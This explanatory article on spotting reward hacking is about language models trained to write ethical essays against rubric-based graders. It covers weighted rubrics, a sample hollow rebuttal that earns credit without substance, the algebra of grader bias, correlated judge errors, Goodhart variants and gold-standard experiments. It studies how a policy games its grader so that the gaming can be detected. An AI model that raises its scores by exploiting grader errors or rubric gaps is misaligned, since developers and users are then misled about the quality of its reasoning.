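# Detecting grader overoptimization in ethical argumentation when no gold-standard judgment exists

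## Why a rising score for ethical arguments is hard to interpret

Developers improve a language model's answers by scoring them and reinforcing those that score well. Ethical arguments have no answer key to supply the score, as mathematics problems can, so developers have another language model, or sometimes a person, grade each text against a list of criteria and use the grade as a proxy for quality. Overoptimization is training or selection that continues after higher grades stop meaning better texts. It can occur wherever models learn from graded writing, but it is especially hard to detect in ethics because there is no agreed correct judgment to check the grader against.

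Suppose a model writes essays on whether a woman may break her promise to her father that she would never move him into a care home. He now has dementia and has fallen twice this month, and she can no longer lift him because of her back. A typical essay scores 60 out of 100 on an argument-quality rubric before training and 85 after, and somebody has to decide whether the essays have improved.

### Where the score comes from

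The *policy* is the model that writes the essays, and the *grader* is whatever scores them. The *training grader* supplies the scores used in training. Researchers may also keep a *reference grader* out of training and use it only as a check.

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes several essays on the same dilemma and the grader scores each one. The training algorithm then makes the policy more likely to write essays like the high-scoring ones and less likely to write essays like the low-scoring ones. This repeats over many dilemmas and many rounds, and developers save copies of the policy, called *checkpoints*, along the way. Best-of-n selection is simpler and leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes n essays, say sixteen, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Both methods search for high scores, and a harder search finds more essays that score high because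 they are good and more that score high because the grader overrates them.

A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria that the grader checks one by one and combines into a score. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning built on 1,000 dilemmas, has a real one. Its 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote about 23,000 criteria, at least 20 for each dilemma, with weights from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that turns such a list into a number. Write w for the weight of a criterion, and let g be 1 if the grader judges that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Then

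$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

An essay earns a higher score by meeting the desirable criteria and avoiding the undesirable ones, and the result lies between 0 and 1. A small invented rubric for the care-home dilemma shows how 60 can become 85.

| Criterion | Weight | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies everyone whom the decision affects | +3 | met | met |
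| States the duty on each side | +3 | met | met |
| Weighs the duties against each other | +3 | not met | not met |
| Addresses an objection to its recommendation | +3 | not met | met |
| Names an assumption behind the argument | +2 | not met | met |
| Recommends a concrete course of action | +2 | met | met |
| Describes the consequences of that action | +2 | met | met |
| Recommends something illegal or harmful | −2 | avoided | avoided |

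The earlier essay earns 12 of the 20 available points and the later one earns 17, with the whole rise coming from two criteria. The later essay still never weighs the promise against the father's safety, which is arguably the main thing an essay on this dilemma ought to do. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how this can happen with a weighted sum, where an answer that misses a critical criterion can recover the lost points on easier ones.

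The 85 is therefore a *proxy score*, a stand-in for the quality the developer wants. A *gold standard* would be a judgment that people accept as correct and can use to check graders. *Gaming*, which many researchers call reward hacking, means raising the proxy score through the grader's errors or the rubric's gaps. The policy need not intend this, since training reinforces whatever happened to score well.

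### What argument-quality criteria measure

Criteria for arguments in general, rather than for one dilemma, have a long history in logic and rhetoric. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) surveys that literature from Aristotle onwards and reduces it to 15 dimensions. One is overall quality, and the other 14 fall into three groups, each with one main dimension and several subordinate ones.

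| Group | Dimension | What a text needs in order to score well |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | **Cogency** | Acceptable premises that are relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to draw it |
| | Local acceptability | Premises that are rationally worthy of belief |
| | Local relevance | Premises that bear on the conclusion |
| | Local sufficiency | Premises that together give enough support |
| Rhetoric | **Effectiveness** | Success in persuading the audience, or in confirming its agreement |
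| | Credibility | A presentation that makes the author worthy of belief |
| | Emotional appeal | Emotions that open the audience to the argument |
| | Clarity | Correct, unambiguous language without needless complexity or digression |
| | Appropriateness | Language in proportion to the issue |
| | Arrangement | Issue, arguments and conclusion in the right order |
| Dialectic | **Reasonableness** | A contribution to resolving the issue that the audience can accept |
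| | Global acceptability | Arguments, and a way of stating them, that the audience accepts as fit for the issue |
| | Global relevance | Material that helps people reach a conclusion |
| | Global sufficiency | Adequate rebuttal of the objections one can foresee |
| All | **Overall quality** | A high verdict on the whole |

The taxonomy in the table uses acceptability instead of truth as a criterion because the truth of a premise is often unclear. This makes the criteria usable in ethics, but it also makes them depend on an audience. Six of the dimensions are rhetorical, and the main one is persuasion, so a text that only becomes more persuasive has improved by definition under this taxonomy. A developer who wanted sounder moral reasoning may not have wanted that. The taxonomy also does not specify how to combine the dimensions. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) describes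 overall quality as a subjective weighting of the other 14 dimensions, so two graders could agree on all 14 and still disagree about overall quality.

In ordinary human writing, good logic and persuasive presentation tend to occur together. When Wachsmuth and colleagues had three annotators score 304 short arguments from debate websites, cogency and effectiveness correlated at 0.81, and each correlated with overall quality at more than 0.8, though the annotators agreed with one another only moderately. A grader can therefore do well on human texts while relying on persuasive presentation as a sign of good logic. That sign may become unreliable during training, because a policy can learn to produce the presentation without the logic. The same data suggest where a policy might gain points most easily. On global sufficiency, 231 of the 304 texts received the lowest score and only one received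 the highest, because few of them rebutted anything, so even a thin rebuttal would stand out.

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) wrote all 15 dimensions as plain questions in a grader's prompt and trained a model on the grader's preferences. They assumed that arguing well makes judging well more likely. The model became more decisive, but its moral judgment did not improve.

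### Meeting the wording of a criterion without its substance

The fourth criterion in the invented rubric, "addresses an objection to its recommendation", is worth 15 of the 100 points. Here is a passage that might earn them:

> Some will object that a promise is a promise, and that her father trusted her to keep it. This objection is serious and deserves our full respect. Even so, once we take every consideration into account, moving him to a care home remains the more compassionate choice.

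The passage names an objection, praises it and repeats the recommendation. It gives a person who holds the objection no reason to drop it. Compare:

> He asked for the promise so that he would be safe with someone who loves him, and he is no longer safe at home. Keeping the promise to the letter would defeat that purpose, even if he asked for it because he foresaw a day like this. She still owes him something, so she should choose a care home near enough for daily visits.

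This version might be wrong. A reader could hold that a promise is binding regardless of its purpose. But that reader now has a claim to answer, and the writer has acknowledged what the promise still requires.

Graders do give credit to hollow text. Mahmoud and colleagues collected cases in which a training grader marked a criterion as met and three stronger graders all denied credit. In the three recurring patterns, the training grader accepted part of a multi-part criterion, treated something unstated as stated, or accepted material on the right topic in place of the specific claim. The hollow passage leaves room for all three errors. If the criterion were "names an objection and rebuts it", a grader might give credit for the naming alone, read "even so" as a rebuttal, or give credit because the paragraph is about promises. The answers in that study concerned medicine and science. The problem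 is probably worse for ethical essays, because deciding whether a sentence amounts to a rebuttal already takes some moral judgment, whereas it is easy to see that a medical answer omits a dose.

Whether credit for the hollow passage is a grader error depends on the criterion's wording. It is an error if the criterion is "names an objection and rebuts it". If the criterion is "addresses an objection", a careful grader could defend the credit, and the fault lies with the rubric. More precise wording only partly solves the problem. Wachsmuth's global sufficiency already requires that a text *adequately* rebut foreseeable objections, but deciding what is adequate still takes much of the judgment that a list of criteria was supposed to replace.

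Language models also have the vocabulary of serious moral thought before any such training begins. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 models and found that they overwhelmingly wrote in the language of the two highest stages on a six-stage scale of moral development, whatever the model's size or the prompt. In some models, the stated justification did not match the chosen action. The study calls this "moral ventriloquism" and suggests that alignment training taught the rhetoric, but cautions that this explanation is inferred from correlations. If it is right, a training grader that rewards the sound of moral reasoning has plenty of such language to select from.

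### Three meanings of "no gold standard"

People who say that ethics has no gold standard may mean that there is no fact of the matter, that there is a fact but nobody can know it, or that experts disagree. "Improvement" means something different in each case.

Several philosophical positions imply that there is no fact about which verdict is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) explains that non-cognitivists think moral claims express attitudes or commitments and do not purport to report facts, while error theorists think moral claims do purport to report facts but none of them is true. People who believe in moral facts can also accept that some moral questions have no determinate answer. If the care-home question has none, an essay's verdict on it cannot be right or wrong. The essay can still misstate how dementia progresses, contradict itself, or rest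 its conclusion on irrelevant premises, and fixing those faults improves it on almost any view.

Beyond such repairs, improvement can mean that judges who know the facts, have time to think, and have heard the best replies would endorse the argument. This test resembles constructivism, which holds that moral truth depends on what an idealized judge, such as an impartial spectator or a fully rational agent, would accept. One can use the test without accepting that theory of truth, but one must still choose which judge to idealize, and constructivists disagree about that. Anyone who denies all evaluative facts faces a further problem. Calling evidence good is also an evaluation, so they cannot say that one argument is really better than another, only that such judges would endorse it.

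Few people defend the claim that there are moral facts beyond human reach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) quotes the realist Russ Shafer-Landau as saying that the claim would leave realists with a coherent position of "about zero appeal". Realists more often hold that people can know some moral facts in favorable conditions. Even on this milder view, a developer evaluating essays has no available answer to check them against. A better essay gives readers better grounds, making them more likely to reach the right conclusion, but nobody can directly confirm that they reached it.

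*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) objects to using popular opinion as a substitute for a gold-standard judgment, because predicting what people will say is a separate skill from reasoning well. Perfectly predicting people's answers to mathematical questions would not make a system good at mathematics, because the system would reproduce their common mistakes.

Experts can disagree even when there are facts about the matter and some of them know those facts. Utilitarians and Kantians have long disagreed about what makes an action right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is disputed whether they would still disagree under ideal conditions. It also says the amount of disagreement varies by question, since nearly all ethicists accept that pain is bad and that parents have a responsibility to care for their children. When experts disagree, "improvement"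 can mean a change that every camp would welcome or a change that is better by the standards of one stated theory.

Some evidence suggests that a rubric can reward reasoning without favoring a particular verdict. For 30 of its dilemmas, *MoReBench* had one group of experts write strong arguments for one conclusion and another group write strong arguments for the opposite. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is reassuring, but 30 dilemmas are too few to prove the point, and the experts wrote in good faith, with no training pressure to raise the score.

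A grader of ethical arguments can be gamed even if there are no moral facts to make one opinion better than another. The people who wrote "addresses an objection" meant something by it, and most of them would say that the hollow passage doesn't do what they meant. They can say so whether moral claims report facts, report facts nobody can know, or report nothing. In all three cases, there is a gap between the score and what its designers would endorse on reflection. Without a gold standard, this gap can't be measured in the easiest way, which is to plot the proxy score against correct judgments and look for the point where they diverge, as researchers do in experiments with an artificial gold standard.

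The lack of a gold standard also affects how one defines gaming. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses a common definition of reward hacking, in which raising an imperfect proxy lowers the true objective, but in ethics nobody can observe the true objective falling. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a definition that is easier to apply, in which the policy learns to cater to the training grader's preferences. The evidence is a high score from that grader and a large gap between its score and a stronger grader's on unfamiliar prompts. One can measure this gap for moral essays, but *Rubric Dropout* acknowledges that the stronger grader is not ground truth either, so the gap shows that the two graders differ without showing which is right.

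### Four readings of a rising score

The rise from 60 to 85 could be a real improvement. In that case, the later essay answers the objection as the passage about the promise's purpose does, and it names an assumption that the argument depends on. Informed judges would then prefer the later essay even if they had never seen the rubric.

A rising score could come from exploited grader errors. For example, the rubric requires a rebuttal, the essay only appears to give one, and the grader awards the points anyway. The rubric is sound in this case, and a better grader would not award the points. Mahmoud and colleagues isolate this possibility by having stronger graders mark the same answers on the same rubric.

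A model that exploits gaps in the rubric is harder to catch, because every mark the grader gives may be correct. The essay might add a false claim about dementia that no criterion penalizes, or list considerations without weighing them. In *MoReBench*, nearly 39% of the criteria concern identifying relevant considerations. Longer answers have more chances to meet these criteria, so the benchmark also reports a score corrected for length. Gaps can also come from the task. When Kilov and colleagues used published dilemmas that set out the morally relevant features, people rated six language models as good as or better than lay writers on every measure. But several of the models were significantly worse than lay writers at finding those features when they were hidden among irrelevant details. A rubric for dilemmas that state the relevant features cannot measure that weakness. To look for such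 gaps, researchers can ask for a *rubric-free judgment*, an overall verdict given without a list of criteria.

Finally, the essays may have shifted toward a style that competent judges disagree about. Some philosophers want an essay on the care-home promise to end in a clear instruction, and others would find one glib. *MoReBench* gives low marks for helpfulness to models that analyze a dilemma from a distance and then suggest a "nuanced compromise" in place of concrete steps. Both that standard and its opposite are defensible. This case differs from a gap in the rubric because at least some of the rubric's authors, on seeing the essays, would stand by the points given for decisiveness, whereas they would reject points gained through a gap. It would be unfair to those authors to call the change gaming, but calling it improvement would take their side in the disagreement.

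A single rise can contain all of these. Of the 25 points in the example, 15 came from the objection and 10 from the assumption. If the essay has the hollow passage but names a real assumption, only the 10 points reflect better work, but the total is still 85.

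## What disagreement between graders can prove in theory

An obvious way to check a score of 85 is to have another grader score the same essays. If the training grader's scores rise a lot and the other grader's do not, at least one of them is scoring the essays wrongly. Simple algebra shows how much more we can conclude.

### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a grader's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. For the average score that grader g gives to the essays from checkpoint t, this becomes

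$$S_g(t) = Q(t) + B_g(t) + \varepsilon_g(t)$$

Q is the average quality of the essays. B is the average amount by which the grader overrates them, negative if the grader underrates them. The last term is noise, such as the same essay scoring 70 on one run and 74 on the next. Averaging over many essays shrinks the noise but leaves the bias. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as a rise in bias during training while quality stays level or falls. Gaming can also accompany real improvement, for instance if quality rises by 5 points and bias by 15.

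Let T stand for the training grader, R for the reference grader, and Δ for the change from an earlier checkpoint to a later one. With the noise averaged away,

$$\Delta S_T = \Delta Q + \Delta B_T \qquad\qquad \Delta S_R = \Delta Q + \Delta B_R$$

and subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$\Delta S_T - \Delta S_R = \Delta B_T - \Delta B_R$$

Subtracting the change in one grader's average score from the change in the other's cancels out any change in essay quality and leaves the difference between their changes in bias. If the training grader's average rises by 20 points and the reference grader's by 5, the training grader's bias rose by 15 points more than the reference grader's. The essays may have become better or worse.

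This result holds for any definition of quality, which is useful in ethics. Suppose one developer defines quality as what well-informed Kantians would endorse, and another defines it as what well-informed utilitarians would endorse. They will attribute different biases to each grader. But switching standards changes both graders' biases by the same amount, so the difference between those biases stays the same. However, we cannot tell from this difference which grader is closer to either standard.

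The subtraction also requires that both graders respond to quality on the same scale. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) models a panel of language-model judges and gives each judge its own "discrimination", a number for how strongly its scores respond to the preference that the panel shares. If the reference grader's score rises only half a point for each point of real improvement, while the other grader's rises a full point, a true gain of 20 widens the gap between them by 10 with no change in bias. The gap can also widen because one grader's scores are already near the maximum. But differences of scale cannot make one score rise and the other fall as long as both graders give better essays higher scores, so opposite movements are stronger evidence than a widening gap.

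### Why a fixed bias cannot bend a curve

*Rubric Dropout*, which trained models on medical and science rubrics, relies on opposite movements of this kind to diagnose gaming. *Rubric Dropout* argues that a grader with a fixed bias shifts its whole curve by a constant and cannot make it fall while the other curve rises. In full, the argument runs:

1. Each grader's average score equals quality plus that grader's bias, on a common scale.
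2. Suppose that each grader's bias is the same at both checkpoints.
3. Then both scores change by exactly the change in quality, and the two curves are parallel.
4. In fact, one curve rises and the other falls.
5. So at least one grader's bias has changed.

This is valid, and it answers the common objection that the reference grader is just stricter. Taking 15 points off every essay would lower a grader's curve without changing its shape.

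Even if at least one bias has changed, we can conclude that the essays got worse only by also assuming that the reference grader's bias did not change. *Rubric Dropout* acknowledges that its comparison cannot rule out a reference grader whose errors change with the policy, and that its conclusions hold if the reference grader's bias is constant but not if it depends on the kind of text. For that reason, it also examines which criteria the training grader wrongly credits and how the policy's answers change.

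The extra premise is doubtful because training changes the essays, and a grader can be fair to short, tentative essays but unfair to long, blunt ones. Suppose the early essays on the care-home promise conclude that the daughter might reasonably consider moving her father, and the later ones tell her to move him this month. If the reference grader marks down blunt advice, its average bias falls between the two checkpoints even though the grader itself hasn't changed.

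### One result, several explanations

Suppose the training grader's average rises 20 points and the reference grader's falls 4. From the equations, we can conclude only that the training grader's bias rose 24 points more than the reference grader's. Each row of this table produces exactly those two changes.

| Explanation | Change in quality | Change in training grader's bias | Change in reference grader's bias |
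|---|---|---|---|
| The policy gamed the training grader | −4 | +24 | 0 |
| The reference grader dislikes the new style | +20 | 0 | −24 |
| Some of both | +8 | +12 | −12 |
| The policy fooled both graders, but one more than the other | −10 | +30 | +6 |

In the first row, the later essays have lost a little of what made the earlier ones good. They also contain hollow rebuttals, which the training grader credits and the reference grader does not. In the second row, the later essays have become direct and well argued. The training grader correctly rewards them, while the reference grader wrongly treats their directness as a lack of nuance.

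The explanations are not equally likely. Training reinforces essays that the training grader overrates, so it pushes that grader's bias upward. It doesn't select for essays that the reference grader underrates, so any change in the reference grader's bias is a side effect. A 24-point fall in that bias is possible but would be surprising. If the two graders have similar biases, the reference grader's bias probably rises too, as in the last row, and the true decline is larger than the 4 points measured.

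The same numbers support two conclusions, one more strongly than the other. The training grader now overrates the essays more than it did before, unless the reference grader became at least 24 points harsher. The essays also got worse, unless the reference grader became at least 4 points harsher, which a change of style could easily cause. A developer with these results therefore has good reason to distrust the 20-point rise but only weak reason to think the essays got worse.

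Another possibility in ethics is that competent judges disagree about the new style. The first two rows might then both be correct, with the training grader matching one group's standard and the reference grader matching the other's. The scores can't show which group is right.

### Why agreement proves less than it seems

If both averages rise by 20 points, the equations imply that the two biases changed by the same amount. The essays improved by 20 points if that amount is zero, and not at all if it is 20. Comparing graders cannot reveal a *shared bias*, which is an error they make in the same direction. For example, two graders that apply the same rubric share its gaps.

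Adding more graders does not solve this. Suppose three graders score the same essays, and we rescale each grader's scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose also that the graders' scores have only one thing in common, a factor F, so that

$$S_i = \lambda_i F + e_i$$

where the errors e are unrelated to F and to one another. The number λ, called a loading, is the correlation between a grader's scores and the common factor. The correlation between any two graders is then the product of their loadings. If the three correlations are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, we can solve for all three loadings:

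$$\lambda_1 = \sqrt{\frac{0.72 \times 0.63}{0.56}} = 0.9 \qquad \lambda_2 = \sqrt{\frac{0.72 \times 0.56}{0.63}} = 0.8 \qquad \lambda_3 = \sqrt{\frac{0.63 \times 0.56}{0.72}} = 0.7$$

Here 0.72 is the correlation between graders 1 and 2, 0.63 is between 1 and 3, and 0.56 is between 2 and 3.

These numbers are the graders' correlations with F, and they measure accuracy only if F is the quality of the essays. The calculation cannot show whether it is. F could be a liking for confident prose. If confidence is unrelated to quality in these essays, all three graders then have a correlation of zero with quality, and the calculation still gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. F could also be a mixture. If it is 0.6 times quality plus 0.8 times confidence, with the two unrelated and each rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the first grader's scores correlate at 0.54 with quality and at 0.72 with confidence.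 All of these possibilities predict the same three correlations between graders, so scoring more essays cannot distinguish them.

Adding a fourth grader helps a little. With six correlations and only four loadings to explain them, we can test whether a single factor is enough. Passing that test still does not show what the factor is.

Researchers who build such models handle the problem in different ways. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* describes its common factor as a preference shared by the panel of judges, and uses correct answers only to test the method afterwards. *CARE* (2026) allows several factors, so that shared tastes can be separate from quality, but one version must then choose which factor to call quality. It picks the one that accounts for the most shared variation. According to the paper, this works well when that variation reflects quality. That assumption is risky for essays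 taken from different stages of training, because the largest difference among them may be whatever the training grader rewarded.

*VoirDire* (2026) uses interventions, changing something that ought not to matter and measuring how the judges' scores respond. For the care-home essays, an editor could make the tone more confident without changing the argument. If all three graders then gave higher scores, they would share a preference for confident prose. But it is hard to change the tone without changing the argument. Replacing "she may move him" with "she must move him" makes the prose more confident, but it also turns a permission into a duty.

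### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Medical statisticians faced a similar problem. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the error rates of several observers when nobody knows a patient's true response. Their method starts with a guess about the true responses, uses it to estimate how often each observer errs, and then uses those error rates to revise the guess. It repeats these steps until the estimates stabilize.

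Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, needed only two tests to estimate error rates, provided that both were applied to two populations with different rates of the disease. Each population yields three independent proportions, which gives six in total for six unknowns: each test's false-positive and false-negative rates, and the prevalence of the disease in each population. Using data from a school district and a sanatorium, they estimated that two skin tests for tuberculosis missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients with culture-proven tuberculosis, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%.

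A developer could apply the same method to essays, treating the two checkpoints as the populations, the two graders as the tests, and "contains a real rebuttal" as the disease. The method would then give each grader's error rates and the share of essays that really rebut an objection before and after training, which is almost everything the developer wants to know.

Hui and Walter assume that each test has the same error rates in both populations. Gaming violates this assumption, because a policy that learns to write hollow rebuttals raises the training grader's false-positive rate from one checkpoint to the next. Hui and Walter also assume that the two tests err independently, both among people who have the disease and among people who do not. They consider this reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Two language models applying the same rubric are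 more like two skin tests, whose errors may be correlated.

If the errors are not independent, the estimated error rates can be far too low. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, discusses three hearing tests given to 666 people, for whom a gold standard was also available. The first test's false-positive rate was estimated at 12.9% without the gold standard, but was 40.1% when measured against it. All the other error rates were also underestimated. Spencer explains that a latent class model in effect defines the hidden condition so as to make the tests' errors as small as possible. If every grader credits hollow rebuttals, the hidden condition becomes "contains something that looks like a rebuttal", and the graders appear highly accurate because they are judged by that definition.

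Spencer's example of criminal trials is closer to ethics. An earlier analysis applied the Hui–Walter method to 411 burglary and auto-theft trials for which both the judge and the jury had given a verdict, and estimated that juries wrongly acquitted about 19% of guilty defendants. But "guilty" could mean that the defendant committed the crime or that the evidence proved it to the legal standard. Some defendants are guilty only in the first sense, and the statistics can't show which sense the estimate measures. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) concludes that anyone using these methods must justify the assumptions partly with a clear clinical definition of the disease and biological knowledge of how the tests work. Ethics has no comparably agreed definition of a good argument.

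Researchers also cannot rely on the data to reveal that errors are dependent. In *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues found problems with the goodness-of-fit tests often used to detect this dependence. Newer models allow for dependent errors, but they need either a correct account of which tests depend on which or further statistical assumptions. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) evaluate some of these models in *Latent Class Log-Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*.

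Suppose a panel of language models labels each essay as containing a real rebuttal or not. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that, without independence or another assumption in its place, the panel's answers are consistent with any true share of real rebuttals from 0% to 100%. The answers might follow the same pattern for real rebuttals as for hollow ones, in which case they carry no information about the share. Assuming that real rebuttals get at least as many positive labels as hollow ones doesn't help, because the two could still get equally many.

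What does help is calibration against some outside source. Suppose experts have checked a sample and found that a grader credits at least a fraction a of real rebuttals and rejects at least a fraction b of hollow ones. If the grader credits a fraction w of all the essays, Chen and colleagues show that the true share θ satisfies

$$\frac{w + b - 1}{b} \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; \frac{w}{a}$$

with the limits cut off at 0 and 1. Take a = 0.9 and b = 0.8. If the grader credits 50% of the early essays and 70% of the later ones, the true share was between 38% and 56% before training and is between 63% and 78% after it. The ranges do not overlap, so the essays have improved in this respect. But suppose the policy has learned to write more convincing hollow rebuttals, and the grader now rejects only half of them. With b = 0.5, the later range runs from 40% to 78%, and the improvement may not have happened.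 The experts therefore have to check essays from the later checkpoint too, and in ethics they have to agree on what a real rebuttal is.

Even without calibration, disagreement between graders limits how accurate they can all be. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) works out every evaluation of a group of judges that is logically consistent with their answers, including evaluations in which their errors are correlated. Suppose two graders disagree on 30 out of 100 yes-or-no marks, and each mark has a right answer. One of them must be wrong on each of the 30, so they cannot both be more than 85% accurate. If they agree on all 100, there is no such limit, because they could both be right every time or wrong every time.

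Language models often make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging how pairs of sentences relate logically, such as whether one follows from the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Even with access to the correct answers, the Dawid–Skene method and accuracy-weighted voting recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost through shared errors.

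Using models from different companies is not enough to avoid this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges built on GPT, Claude and Grok. On a general set of paired answers, each judge was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. On pairs about safety, a topic nearer to ethics, average accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60. Both studies needed correct answers to identify the errors, so nobody can repeat them directly on contested moral essays, but there is no obvious reason to expect the errors to be more independent there.

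### Which forms of Goodhart's law a second grader can expose

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. The mechanisms produce different kinds of bias, so adding a second grader exposes some of them better than others.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the effect of selecting on a noisy measure. When a developer keeps the best-scoring of sixteen essays, the winner is probably good, but grading error probably raised its score too. If quality and error follow normal distributions with the same spread, error accounts for half of the winner's lead on average, so an essay that scores 20 points above the mean is about 10 points better. Averaging over many winners doesn't remove this error, because selection favors essays whose scores were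 too high. A reference grader with independent errors easily reveals it by scoring the winners about 10 points above the mean. But the gap between the two graders' scores doesn't mean that optimization did harm, since the winners are still better than the average essay.

The amount of harm depends on how often very large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when errors are normally distributed. If large errors are common enough, specifically if they follow a power law with a thicker tail than that of quality, higher scores go with *lower* quality among the top-scoring cases. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, study an idealized version of the milder case, in which quality is normally distributed and the grader learns from pairwise comparisons. They prove that the true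 gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread of quality, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. K is a limit on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimized policy's outputs have moved from the starting policy's. Once K exceeds the logarithm, allowing the policy to move further cannot raise the limit on real improvement. An independent reference grader's curve should then level off while the training grader's may keep rising.

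*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimization produces texts outside the range in which the measure worked. Few of the human-written arguments that Wachsmuth and colleagues examined rebut anything, so a grader that learned from such texts could do well by treating more rebuttals as better. An essay with twelve one-sentence rebuttals is outside that range. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that this form is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because behavior changes sharply. A second grader exposes the problem only if it scores unusual texts differently from the first. If both graders learned from the same ordinary essays, both may give the essay with twelve rebuttals full marks.

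*Causal* Goodhart occurs when a policy produces a sign of quality without its usual cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a grader may learn to reward length, and selecting for high grades then yields longer answers that are no better. Length may be a smaller problem with recent graders. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 language-model judges and found almost no bias toward longer answers, though it warns against generalizing beyond the one rubric it used. In ethical essays, the rebuttal is a likelier example. People who mention an objection have usually thought about the other side, but a policy can learn to mention one without doing so. The reference grader helps only if it checks what the rebuttal says and does not also reward the mere mention of an objection.

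In *adversarial* Goodhart, an agent with its own goals responds to the measure. One variety is the cobra effect, named after a story about colonial India in which the British paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Training a policy with rewards has the same structure, even if the policy has no intent. Keeping the reference grader out of training ensures that the policy gets no reward for exploiting that grader's particular errors. This protection weakens if the policy can work out what language-model graders generally score highly and writes accordingly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes its 2022 models as unlikely to be capable of such strategies, but says later models might be and cautions against extrapolating its results to them.

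### Conditions for a sound inference

How independent the graders must be depends on what one wants to infer. If both scores rise, one can conclude that the essays improved only if the graders share no bias that training could exploit. If the reference score falls, one can still conclude that the essays got worse, because a shared bias toward the new style would mean the true decline is larger than the measured one. In either case, a useful reference grader makes different mistakes from the training grader. In Hossain and colleagues' general test, the errors of leading models from different companies correlated at 0.42 on average, while those of a leading model and a small open-weight one correlated at only 0.07. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so using one for its independence means accepting frequent errors.

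The reference grader's errors must also change by less than the effect in question. An intervention like those in *VoirDire* can test this. Editors rewrite a sample of early essays in the style of the later ones, keeping the arguments, and the reference grader scores both versions. If the rewritten essays lose 4 points, then a 4-point fall during training could be due entirely to style, and the training grader's 20-point rise would then be gaming with no change in quality. If they lose 24 points, the essays may have improved by the full 20. The test depends on the editors' judgment that the arguments are the same, and editors with different moral views may judge that differently.

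Finally, developers should say in advance which change would count as evidence of gaming. With enough graders, criteria and checkpoints, some score will fall by chance. Ten independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 40% chance of producing at least one. Developers can also easily explain any result after the fact, by calling a reference grader discerning when its scores fall and lenient when they rise. A developer who suspects hollow rebuttals could predict that the reference grader's marks for addressing an objection will fall while its marks for describing consequences will not. A grader that merely penalized the new style would probably lower both marks, so this pattern would be better evidence of gaming than a fall in the total score.

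## Experiments that build a gold standard on purpose

Comparing graders cannot show which of them is right, so some researchers pick one grader and define its scores as correct. They keep that grader out of training, optimize a policy against an imperfect copy of it, and track how the policy's "correct" score changes. These experiments show overoptimization from start to finish, but their definition of quality is artificial.

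### The 2022 experiment

The template is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. They wanted to measure how quality changes under optimization, but the changes are small, and detecting them takes a great many human judgments. They therefore used a reward model in place of human judges. A reward model is a language model adapted to output a score for a text. The experiment had five steps.

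1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from an earlier OpenAI project and declared it the gold standard.
2. A policy wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of requests. The gold model scored 100,000 pairs, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair counted as preferred.
3. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict these preferences. Each of these served as a proxy.
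4. They optimized a policy against one proxy, using either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning.
5. The gold model scored the resulting answers, and they plotted its average score against the KL divergence from the starting policy.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

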